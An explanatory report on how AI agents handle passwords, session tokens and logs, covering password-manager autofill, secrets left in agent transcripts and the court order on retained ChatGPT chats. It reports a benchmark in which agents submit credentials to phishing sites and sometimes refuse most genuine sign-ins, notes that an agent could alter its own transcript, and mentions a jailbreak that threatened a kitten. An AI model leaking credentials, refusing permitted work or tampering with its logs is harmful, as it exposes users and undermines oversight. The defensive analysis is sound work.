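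*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), a paper about keeping passwords from malicious code on web pages, describes how a password manager fills in a form. The manager puts the password's actual characters into the page's structure, where they stay at least until the user submits the form. A tool that gave an agent the contents of every field could therefore reveal a password that the agent never typed. ChatGPT's Computer History, however, reportedly skips masked fields.

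The safest design stops the agent from reading the page in any form until the password is gone. OpenAI and 1Password have each built something close to this.

### Taking control of the browser

ChatGPT agent used a browser on OpenAI's computers. When it reached a sign-in page, it paused and asked the user to take over. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control. Once the user had typed a password and handed back control, the next screenshot would have shown the user's account.

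OpenAI now offers cloud browser, which also runs on its computers. The first version worked only on public pages and stopped if a website required a sign-in, according to the July 2026 text of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on August 25.

When the agent reaches the clinic's sign-in page, it now pauses, and a separate AI model checks the request for signs of phishing. Amira can check the website's address and a preview of the form before she enters her username and password. OpenAI says these go directly to the remote browser, that the model can't see them, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the browser has to hold the password until it submits the form, so the password still passes through a computer that OpenAI runs.

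Users can still take over the cloud browser, such as when the agent gets stuck, but OpenAI's current instructions don't repeat the old promise about screenshots. If screenshots continued while the user typed, the dots that mask a password would protect it, but a one-time code would be exposed on the many websites that display it. The sign-in form is the safer choice for Amira where it's available.

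In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and the agent see the same page in a built-in browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells people to enter credentials in that browser and never in the chat. It says ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, but doesn't say whether ChatGPT stops reading the page during that time.

### Letting a password manager fill it in

The password manager company 1Password released its first autofill feature for agents in October 2025. One of its rules for the feature was that "raw credentials should never enter the LLM context", meaning the language model's working context. A version for Claude followed on July 16, 2026 (MacRumors, *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords*, 2026).

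With this version, Claude would sign Amira in by going to the clinic's website and requesting a login from 1Password. 1Password would treat the details of the request as untrusted and use them only to find matching logins. It would then show Amira which login Claude had requested, and she could approve the request with her fingerprint, choose a different login or refuse.

1Password's desktop app then encrypts the login and sends it to its browser extension. The extension fills in the password only if the page matches a website saved with that login. Meanwhile, Claude stops reading the page. The extension submits the form and checks whether the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the fields before Claude can read the page again.

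According to 1Password, Claude receives the login's title, username and saved websites, and the result of the sign-in. The password never passes through Anthropic's systems. The extension keeps the approved login encrypted in memory until the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass. It also hides its buttons in the tab that Claude controls, so Claude can't click them to reach another login.

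Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the feature as a beta for paying customers. 1Password says it works only on Macs and supports passwords and one-time codes but not passkeys. Websites that use a "Sign in with Google" button may not work properly.

Google offers a similar arrangement in Chrome, where its Gemini assistant can carry out tasks on websites. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Google Password Manager can sign in for the user without sharing passwords with Gemini. Users can let Gemini sign in to a website automatically until they withdraw permission, whereas 1Password asks for permission again in each new agent session. Google's approach is more convenient, but 1Password's gives Amira a chance to notice a sign-in she didn't expect. Google makes the password manager and the assistant, so users rely on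 one company to keep their passwords from Gemini.

### Where the password can remain

The table counts the places where Amira's password can be during or after the task. It leaves out her password manager's vault and the clinic's database because both exist whether or not she uses an agent. The database should hold only a salted hash of the password.

| Place | She tells the agent | She uses OpenAI's sign-in form | 1Password fills it in for Claude |
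|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Model's working context | Yes | No | No |
| Typing command | Yes | No | No |
| Stored record of the task | Yes | No | No |
| Browser page, until the form goes through | Yes | Yes, on OpenAI's computer | Yes, on her Mac |
| Password manager's extension | No | No | Yes, encrypted, for up to nine hours |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The total for telling the agent understates the problem, because the stored record can last for months while the copy on the page normally lasts for seconds. If the company keeps the chat until Amira deletes it, and the clinic never makes her change her password, the password in the chat could stay usable indefinitely.

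By this count, OpenAI's form does slightly better than 1Password, but I would not choose between them on that basis alone.

1Password's extra copy of the password is encrypted and stays on Amira's Mac, while OpenAI's form sends the password to another company's computer. Malware on the Mac could defeat either method, by recording what she types into the form or by interfering with 1Password, which lists such interference among the risks it accepts. These comparisons rely on the companies' own descriptions of their products.

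### Agents that send passwords to the wrong site

An agent that has the password also decides where to enter it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven AI models make that decision. The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health services, and gave the models made-up account details and simple tools for opening pages and submitting forms. Each phishing case had a matching genuine one, so that a model couldn't score well just by refusing to sign in anywhere. Everything ran on a closed test system, and they counted a leak only when a model submitted account information to an unauthorised destination.

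In one part of the test, the user gave the agent a link and told it to sign in. The share of phishing cases in which a model leaked information ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In another part, the agent's task was to sort an inbox, and nobody asked it to sign in. All the models leaked less often, but they left more genuine tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine tasks on which it submitted nothing rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

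Some of these leaks were less serious than giving a password to a fraudster, though they were still failures. The researchers counted a password as leaked if the agent sent it to the right address over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the network might read it. Opus 4.8 leaked the password in 90.6% of the cases with an unencrypted connection, but in only 9.4% of those with a misspelled address. Each type of warning sign appeared in 32 of the 256 phishing cases, so unencrypted connections account for about 29 of the model's 80 leaks.

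Most of the models leaked less often when they were told the correct address and instructed to check it. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine tasks. But the model still makes the decision. 1Password compares the addresses in its own software, so it wouldn't fill in the clinic's password at a misspelled address even if the model were fooled.

Password managers don't protect everything the agent might reveal. In the benchmark, models that submitted a login often also filled in a second page with fields for identity and financial details. 1Password for Claude doesn't handle identities or credit cards, so an agent that needs these may get them from the chat instead. The benchmark didn't include the newest models, which may be harder to fool, and it didn't measure how many passwords remained in logs.

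### How passkeys remove the password

A passkey replaces the password with two mathematically related keys. When Amira creates one for the clinic's website, her phone or password manager keeps a private key and gives the website a public key. At each sign-in, the website sends a challenge, which is a new random value, and her device signs it. In simplified form:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, website address)

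The clinic checks the signature with the public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. The private key never appears on the screen, and the website never receives it. An agent's log might contain a signature, but the next sign-in will have a different challenge, so the old signature won't work.

When an agent signs in with a passkey, the browser supplies the address of the website it is actually visiting. If the agent follows a link to a fake clinic, the fake site can't obtain a signature that the real clinic will accept. Passkeys address both the lasting copies of a password and the risk of sending it to the wrong site.

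Websites usually require proof that the user is present, so the device checks a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. If the agent is using a browser on Amira's Mac, she can touch the fingerprint sensor when the agent reaches the sign-in page. This is harder with a browser in a data centre. A phone can use its passkey to sign in on another computer, but the standard method uses Bluetooth to check that the two devices are close together.

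Because agents can't use passkeys directly, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate equivalent for them. The paper is mainly about agents that write software, which often inherit whatever credentials are on the developer's computer, such as access tokens that anyone holding them can use. Its proposal would instead tie an agent's credential to hardware. A key that can't leave the hardware can't end up in a prompt or a log, though software that took control of the agent might still be able to use it.

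OpenAI applies a related idea to card payments. According to the Filipino version of its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet gives the checkout a substitute credential, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details. The user approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI began releasing Wallet to Pro subscribers in the United States on November 13.

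### What the agent can do after signing in

None of these methods limits what the agent can read once it is inside the account. To move Amira's appointment, it has to open her appointments page, which may also show why she is seeing the doctor. The agent may take a screenshot of that page, and the screenshot can stay in the task's record even though the password was never recorded there. OpenAI says that the user's data settings determine how ChatGPT handles information from websites.

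The agent can also act in the account. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, point out that agents inherit the user's full privileges in a signed-in session, including access to payments and account settings. 1Password says its guarantees don't cover what the agent does there. OpenAI and Google design their agents to ask for confirmation before important actions, which should help if Amira reads the request carefully. OpenAI's cloud browser also keeps the user signed in for later tasks until the sign-in expires or the user clears the browser's data.

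Hiding the password from the agent still provides some protection at this stage. Many websites require it again before they let someone change an email address or a bank account, and an agent that doesn't know it has to go back to Amira or her password manager.

If the agent cancels the appointment instead of moving it, the clinic's records will show that Amira signed in correctly and cancelled. Jones and colleagues found that websites have no reliable way to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, so the clinic may not be able to tell who did it.

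## Session-only secrets in agents' logs and browser profiles

If an agent cancels Amira's appointment by mistake, its log may be the only evidence that she didn't do it herself. Many agents record every command they issue and everything it returns. But the same log can contain the session token that kept Amira signed in, or a temporary key that a program printed.

### How temporary secrets get into the record

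An agent uses tools, which are programs that run commands, read files or control a browser. The agent's software copies whatever a tool returns into the task's transcript so that the model can read it. Secrets can therefore end up in the transcript without anyone typing them.

Suppose Ben asks a coding agent why one of his programs has stalled. The agent lists everything running on his computer, including the command that started the program, which contains an access key. The key is now in the transcript, and at the next step the software sends it to the AI company. *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper on keeping private data out of transcripts, describes a similar real leak, found in a local audit of agent logs. In that case the key was inside a longer expression, where simple secret scanners tend to miss it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors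 look for secrets in source code and don't cover those that a program prints and a model then reads.

*Soei* (2026), which proposes a safer format for agent logs, gives figures for one developer's work over five months. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 of 45 sessions, across 1,326 records. Only 44 of those records were the developer's own prompts. The rest were the agents' messages and the commands they issued. The most certain matches came from five tokens, which appeared 208 times in total. A developer who remembered pasting a token once could easily not know that the log held 40 copies of it. These figures cover only one person, so they can't show how common the problem is.

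When an agent opens the user's email to fetch a one-time code, the code enters the agent's transcript along with the rest of the email, which remains there after the code stops working. The website then issues a session token, which normally stays in the browser. The token can also enter the transcript if a tool prints the browser's traffic, as a coding agent might while debugging a sign-in page.

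Agents also have their own credentials. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) examined what Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI leave on a computer, and found transcripts and sign-in data that other software in the user's account could often read. The sign-in data can include refresh tokens, which might keep a thief signed in after the first token expires. Kramer adds that security teams watch browser profiles more closely than agents' files. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) reports that many of the 14 AI tools it examined store credentials in plaintext.

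### What Claude Cowork left behind

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work and is part of the Claude Desktop app. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Pluto Security read the Mac app's logs, analysed its code and followed sessions from start to deletion. They give no version number, so their findings describe the app as it was that month.

Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the Mac, and erased the machine's session disk each time it started. When a user sent a task from a phone, a parent agent on the Mac created a child agent to carry it out. But Cowork stored the records of these sessions on the Mac, outside the virtual machine, so erasing the disk did not affect them.

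When the researchers deleted a session in the app, Cowork removed the session's screenshots but left the child agents' audit logs on the disk, where they took up 3.5 MB in the tests. These logs contained the model's reasoning and every tool call with its input and result. They could also contain screenshots encoded as text, so a picture might survive in a log after Cowork had deleted the image file. The app's main log kept the user's messages from all sessions, including deleted ones.

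Pluto Security described what these logs record but did not count the secrets in them. If a child agent had read a file containing an access key, deleting the session would have removed the conversation from the app but left the key in the logs on the Mac, where the user would have had no reason to look.

The researchers also found that the log files' permissions let any user or program on the computer read them. Folder permissions can still keep other people's accounts out, but they wouldn't stop an infostealer running in the user's own account from reading the logs.

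### Whether Anthropic has fixed it

Pluto Security was privately reporting some other security problems to Anthropic, but its post mentions no reply about the logs. In its release notes for June 5 to 23, Anthropic (2026) listed more places in the app where users could delete a Cowork session, but no fix for logs that outlast a session.

The closest thing to an answer is in Anthropic's early December documentation for a separate edition of Claude Desktop, which companies use with models hosted by other providers. Anthropic says of the audit log that "the app deletes the file with its session". It doesn't mention child agents, so it's unclear whether the files that survived in March would now be deleted too. In this edition, the audit log is unencrypted and no setting turns it off. Sessions stay until the user deletes them, unless an administrator sets a limit of 1 to 3,650 days of inactivity.

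Cleaning up the Mac may not remove every copy of the screenshots. When Cowork uses a browser, automated safety checks can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic says it can keep a copy in its record of the check.

### The user's own browser

A browser profile is the folder where a browser keeps a person's cookies, history and settings. The version of Cowork that Pluto Security examined could control the user's own Chrome through an optional extension. The agent's tabs were in a separate group but used the same profile and cookies as the user's tabs.

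The agent therefore didn't need a copy of any session token. If Amira was signed in to her bank in one tab, the agent could in principle open the bank in another tab and be signed in too. If it signed in to the clinic for her, the cookie would normally stay in her profile after the task, because deleting the Cowork session does not sign her out of websites.

Among other precautions, the researchers advise people to close sensitive tabs before letting Claude control the computer. That keeps the tabs out of screenshots, but their cookies stay in the browser. A separate Chrome profile, signed in only to the accounts the task requires, would protect Amira better.

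### Claude Code's transcripts

Anthropic warns of a similar problem in Claude Code. If a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to a plaintext transcript on the user's computer. Only the operating system's file permissions protect the transcript.

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. Before version 2.1.248, this included transcripts of sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork. Since that version, Claude Code has normally kept those transcripts indefinitely unless someone sets a limit, so a key that the agent printed in one of these sessions can stay on the disk for years.

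Users can turn transcripts off, shorten the retention period or forbid the agent to read credential files. They can also use one command to delete everything Claude Code has stored for a project except a few kinds of file. One exception is a heap snapshot, a copy of the program's working memory that someone may have saved to investigate a fault. It contains the whole conversation and any credentials the program held, and neither the command nor the automatic cleanup deletes it.

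### What users think is left

In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) studied how well people understand what these agents do and leave behind. Their example was OpenClaw, which people extend with add-ons called skills. They collected security reports, news stories and tutorials about it, then interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38. Some had little technical background, some had used or configured AI tools, and others were experts who had deployed or inspected agents. The participants discussed installing a skill and having an agent get a programming project to run, and commented on rough sketches of screens for auditing an agent.

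Twelve of the 16 participants knew that skills could be risky but couldn't say concretely what a skill could do. Several thought of files or API keys as sensitive but overlooked browser data or programs left running in the background. People with and without technical experience doubted that they could tell what an agent had changed, or that uninstalling it would remove everything. One asked how they would know whether it had "left some credential file somewhere", a worry that the Cowork findings suggest was reasonable.

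The participants cared more about inspecting the results afterwards than about getting more warnings beforehand. They wanted to see what the agent had touched, in what order and why. One asked for "a summary of what is still there now, not just a log". An ordinary log wouldn't provide that summary, and it would be another record left behind.

Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, a mock-up that shows an agent's actions, the permissions it used, the reason for each step and the changes that remain. They tested it with 12 other people, who also reviewed tasks using a chat-style summary and a simple log.

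| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With AgentTrace, people more often named the files and scheduled tasks to check, whereas with the ordinary summary they tended to propose vague remedies such as uninstalling the agent. The improvement is large, but the test was small, and the screens displayed the kinds of change that the questions asked about. The test also used prepared records, so it does not show that a working agent could reliably collect all this information. None of the three test scenarios centred on a leftover session token.

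### Removing the copy or making it useless

A remedy for a leaked credential can either remove the copy or end the credential's validity.

| Remedy | Does it remove the copy? | Does it make the copy useless? |
|---|---|---|
| Short validity | No | Yes, once the secret expires |
| Revocation when the task ends | No | Yes, from then on |
| Narrow scope | No | No, but a thief can do less with it |
| Binding to one device | No | Mostly, on any other device |
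| Redaction before logging | It prevents the copy, if the filter recognises the secret | No |
| Disposable work environment | Only copies inside the environment | No |

*Short validity* works only if every secret in the log is short-lived. If an access token expires after an hour but the refresh token beside it lasts 60 days, a thief who reads the log has up to 60 days to use it. Many connections don't use temporary tokens. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited tokens in place of a password. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that short-lived credentials limit the damage from any one leak, but it describes systems in which agents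 never hold long-lived secrets as an open research problem. 1Password's arrangement with Claude comes close to such a system for website passwords.

*Revocation* has to happen at the service that issued the token, because deleting the agent's files is not enough. Anthropic says that in the edition of Claude Desktop for other providers' models, some sign-ins stay in a Mac's keychain after the user deletes the app's data folder. To end them, the user has to disconnect each server before deleting the folder or revoke the sign-in at the service. If the agent uses Amira's own browser session, revoking it when the task ends signs her out as well. The clinic could avoid this by giving the agent a separate session.

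A separate session could also have a *narrow scope*. Amira's own cookie gives access to everything she can see, whereas a token limited to moving appointments would be of little use to someone who wanted her medical history. But the software has to request the right permissions. In the edition for other providers' models, some connectors and company sign-ins requested broader access than the administrator had configured, a fault Anthropic fixed in June.

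*Device binding* helps most when a log leaves the computer, as it can when someone switches machines. If an administrator allows it, users of that edition can export their sessions to an unencrypted file and move them to a new machine. The export leaves out stored sign-ins and connector tokens, but Anthropic warns that it includes any passwords or API keys written in the sessions. The file therefore also contains, as plain text, any token that appears in a conversation. If that token worked only on the old machine, someone who found the file would gain little from it, though malware on the old machine might still be able to use it.

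*Redaction* is the only remedy in the table that keeps the secret out of the log from the start. Much as Playwright does with passwords, *SlotGuard* replaces each secret with a stand-in before the transcript goes to the AI company, and restores the real value only when a command runs on the user's computer. In the five months of records that *Soei* analysed, filtering before storage reduced the number of records with credential-like matches from 1,326 to none. However, the search detects only familiar patterns, so other secrets may remain.

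Removing secrets from a log afterwards is harder. Willison (2026) released *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, a tool he uses to check transcripts before publishing them. It searches for secrets that the user supplies, including some encoded forms. This works better for permanent keys than for session tokens, which change at every sign-in and which most users have never seen.

A *disposable environment* is a work area that the software erases after use. Logs stored outside it can remain, as they did with Cowork's virtual machine, whose disk was temporary. Secrets are also exposed while the environment exists. In April 2026, Pluto Security examined a test version of Anthropic's cloud service for running agents and found that any program inside the isolated area could read the token the area used for its network connections.

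I would prioritise revoking session tokens over redacting them. A redaction filter has to recognise every secret, while a service can cancel a token without knowing how many copies exist. Redaction matters more for fixed keys, because people may not think to cancel one until someone has misused it.

### Deleting the log or keeping the evidence

Someone investigating the cancelled appointment would want the log that a cautious user would delete. Pluto Security said in its guide to securing Cowork that the surviving logs are useful for incident response but could cause problems under data retention rules.

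Institutions can have both problems at once. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, an assessment for its staff, warned that session data might stay on a laptop indefinitely or vanish when technicians wiped the machine, neither of which the university controlled. Some individuals want to keep everything. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code logs and called their deletion after 30 days a "nasty default". He recommended a setting that postpones it for 274 years.

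Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced that Enterprise customers' compliance teams can retrieve transcripts of both products from Anthropic's servers, including prompts, responses and tool activity. This closes a gap that had worried Syracuse and Pluto Security, but it also puts another copy of the transcripts on a server, with its own retention period. In late November, Anthropic said that administrators still couldn't centrally delete the Cowork history on employees' computers.

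Even a complete log may be poor evidence. An agent with access to its own transcript could change it, and Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* reports that Anthropic added a rule against this in July 2026 for sessions in which Claude Code works with fewer approvals. The edition of Claude Desktop for other providers' models can sign the entries in its audit log so that changes are detectable, but Anthropic says the app doesn't check the signatures and that they don't reveal entries removed from the end. The Cowork logs from March, which could have kept an access key for months, also didn't record whether an instruction such as the order to cancel came from the user's phone or the desktop.

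Most of the conflict between keeping records and protecting credentials is avoidable. An investigator needs to know that the agent signed in to the clinic at 9:03 and pressed "Cancel", but rarely needs the session token. *Soei* filtered out the secrets it recognised and kept 42,398 events in a log designed to reveal tampering, which was a fifth of the size of the original transcripts.

Private content is harder to separate from the evidence. To learn why the agent cancelled, the investigator may have to read the message it misunderstood, which could describe Amira's illness. It would be reasonable to keep the list of actions longer than the full text, but someone still has to decide how long to keep each. Amira will discover the mistake by Thursday, when she arrives at the clinic, but a company may not notice a break-in for months.

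## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to save ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as possible evidence. OpenAI had promised to erase such chats within 30 days.

### What the publishers were looking for

The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to train its AI models. Other news publishers brought similar cases in the same court. They also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, which lets people read them without paying.

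To prove the claim about answers, the publishers need to know what ChatGPT has written for ordinary users, and only OpenAI has that record. The publishers had produced examples, but OpenAI (2025) told the court that these came from paid experts who manipulated the model, in one case by threatening to kill a kitten unless ChatGPT completed articles word for word. If such examples don't count, the publishers have a good reason to ask for real conversations. OpenAI replies that it offered them a sample of the tens of billions of chats it kept anyway, and that they took almost six months to propose how to draw one.

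A company facing a lawsuit in the US generally has to suspend routine deletion of relevant material, a duty called a litigation hold. The publishers suing OpenAI argue that this duty bound it from the day the Times sued, even without a court order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI says it told the Times in February 2024 that keeping every chat indefinitely would be disproportionate, and that the Times didn't object for ten months.

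### The order of May 2025

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused. But she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, and by May the company had not committed to doing so.

On May 13, Wang (2025), in a two-page *Order*, told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether because of a user's request or a privacy law. She narrowed the order's scope at a hearing two weeks later. OpenAI's statement to its users, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), listed the products the order covered.

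| Product | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| The API, through which developers use OpenAI's models in their own software | Yes, in most cases |
| The API under a Zero Data Retention agreement | No, because OpenAI had stored nothing |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

The order also covered temporary chats, which people choose because they don't want a record. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025) reports that OpenAI began keeping deleted and temporary chats in mid-May but did not tell users until June 5. For about three weeks, someone could have shared a secret in a temporary chat without knowing that OpenAI was keeping it.

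### Whether people delete the chats that matter

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she refused in a second *Order* on May 16 (Wang, 2025). She repeated a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which someone who has been using ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all their searches. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she had asked.

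Her concern was about sampling. Nobody can read tens of billions of chats, so the two sides planned to analyse a sample. If users delete a share d of their chats, and copied articles appear at a rate k in the chats they keep and x in those they delete, then

rate in all chats = (1 − d)k + dx

As an invented example, suppose users delete 10% of their chats, and copied articles appear in one in a million of the kept chats but ten in a million of the deleted ones. The rate across all chats is then 1.9 in a million, about twice what a sample of kept chats would show. If people delete chats for reasons unrelated to copying, the kept and deleted chats have the same rate, and a sample of kept chats is enough to estimate it.

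OpenAI objected that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide what they had done. It also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on June 26, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

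The inference is reasonable for ChatGPT, but OpenAI had a much better argument about the API. Its business customers couldn't choose to delete an incriminating record, because OpenAI deleted all their stored records after 30 days. Wang kept the API in the order anyway.

Even for ChatGPT, OpenAI might not have needed to keep every deleted chat to find out whether they differed from the ones users kept. It could have tested a random sample and deleted the rest on schedule. Wang had invited proposals for such a test, and on May 27 she endorsed one from OpenAI, but she left the full order in force while the two sides worked on it. The publishers later described the results in a court filing, but those results are redacted in the public version.

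### The end of the duty

Wang told OpenAI at the May hearing that the order was "not forever" and that user data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The general duty to keep deleted chats lasted four and a half months. OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end it as of September 26, 2025, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York filed on October 9.

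The agreement let OpenAI resume deleting new data, but the company still had to keep most of what it had already saved. It no longer had to keep saved data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had identified, many of them small news sites, wherever the users were.

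In an October update to its statement, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. That period starts before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and that it would not give it to the Times or the court "at this time".

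### Twenty million chats for the publishers

The dispute over which chats OpenAI had to hand over was separate from the preservation order. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, all from before that order, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI later refused to produce the full sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang ordered the company to do so in November 2025. Wang said OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk, given the court's limits on who could see the data.

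OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found those interests adequately protected because the sample was a small part of the whole, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order governed the use of the evidence. He also rejected OpenAI's comparison with wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their communications.

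That distinction fits Ben, who chose to use ChatGPT, but not Amira, whose message about the clinic could be in one of his chats. Like someone on a tapped phone line, she didn't know another party was receiving her words. She would have to rely entirely on the safeguards, and removing her name might not hide her identity if the chat described her illness and where she lived.

Removing more would make the logs less useful. According to the publishers, OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of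 protected text.

Anthropic has also faced such demands. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complains that the Times and Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness, in another case, to produce five million of its users' conversations.

### How the case stood in late 2026

OpenAI had fought to withhold the sample of 20 million chats, but in October it cited the sample in its defence. Its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in it, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers, who had fought to get the sample, had asked the court in July to bar OpenAI from relying on it.

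The news outlets allege that OpenAI deleted some of the selected chats even after the May 2025 order and replaced more than a million of them. They also allege that OpenAI wrongly told the court for two years that it couldn't search its logs for their articles. OpenAI says the outlets are trying to "rewrite history" and want an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

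Twenty-four instances in 20 million chats is 1.2 per million. If the sample is representative, which the publishers deny, every ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 instances. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that copying is very rare even if the publishers are right that it has happened thousands of times.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting on November 2 for a ruling on whether they could win part of the case without a trial.

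### Why a deletion promise has limits

OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days always had an exception for legal obligations. For any copy that still exists when a legal hold begins, and that the hold covers, the rule is

earliest deletion = the later of the policy's date and the end of the hold

A court order cannot preserve copies that a company has already erased or never made, so this one had no effect on API customers with Zero Data Retention agreements. Temporary chats were vulnerable because OpenAI stored them briefly.

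ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt for a different reason. Its chats exist on servers, but OpenAI told the publishers that it did not have legal possession or control of them, and the court left them out. Another judge could decide differently about a similar product. If nobody recorded a conversation, however, a court can't recover it, though it might order the company to record later ones.

Zero Data Retention is still a setting on OpenAI's own servers, so customers have to trust that it works. Apple and WhatsApp have built systems meant to make it technically difficult for the operator to keep anything.

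### What happened to one screenshot

Suppose Ben, in New York, attached a screenshot of Amira's message to a ChatGPT chat in the spring of 2025, and ChatGPT's reply mentioned her appointment. OpenAI told the court that it was preserving text prompts and outputs, so the screenshot may have been deleted on schedule. The reply, a derived copy, was among the text outputs that OpenAI said it was preserving.

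| Date | Event | The screenshot | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2025 | Ben uploads the screenshot | Kept until he deletes the chat | The same |
| May 10 | Ben deletes the chat | Due to go by June 9 | Due to go by June 9 |
| May 13 | Wang issues her order | Probably still due to go by June 9 | Held with no end date |
| September 26 | The duty ends for new data | Probably gone | Still held |
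| October 9 | The court files the agreement | Probably gone | Still held, but not if Ben had been in London |
| November 2026 | The case is still undecided | Probably gone | No end date in the agreement |

Ben did nothing after May 10, yet the reply, which was due to be deleted by June 9, no longer had a deletion date. He couldn't have learned this from OpenAI before June 5, and Amira would have had no reason to look.

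### Retention terms in late 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's page *How is data retained in the macOS app?* still warned that "recent legal developments" might affect how long OpenAI kept data. The version from late November, *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, drops that notice but keeps the exception for legal reasons. The table compares OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's.

| Data | Normal retention period | Exceptions | Use for training |
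|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted ChatGPT chat, November 2026 | Up to 30 days after deletion | Security, law, or a chat already separated from the user's identity | Depends on the user's setting |
| Temporary ChatGPT chat, November 2026 | Up to 30 days, for safety | Becomes a regular chat if the user saves it | No, unless the user saves it |
| Screenshot taken by ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days | None listed for screenshots | Personal accounts could opt out |
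| Screenshot taken by Claude for a business customer, March 2026 | Up to 30 days | Anthropic and the customer can agree on other terms | No, unless the customer opts in or reports the material |

Anthropic says it keeps a business customer's screenshots for those 30 days to help enforce its usage policy. While OpenAI stored ChatGPT agent's screenshots, a limited number of its staff and contractors could view them to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters. They could also use the screenshots to improve OpenAI's models unless the user had opted out.

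OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists legal obligations as an exception for deleted chats but doesn't repeat it for temporary ones, although the 2025 court order applied to both. People who choose temporary chats probably need the warning most.

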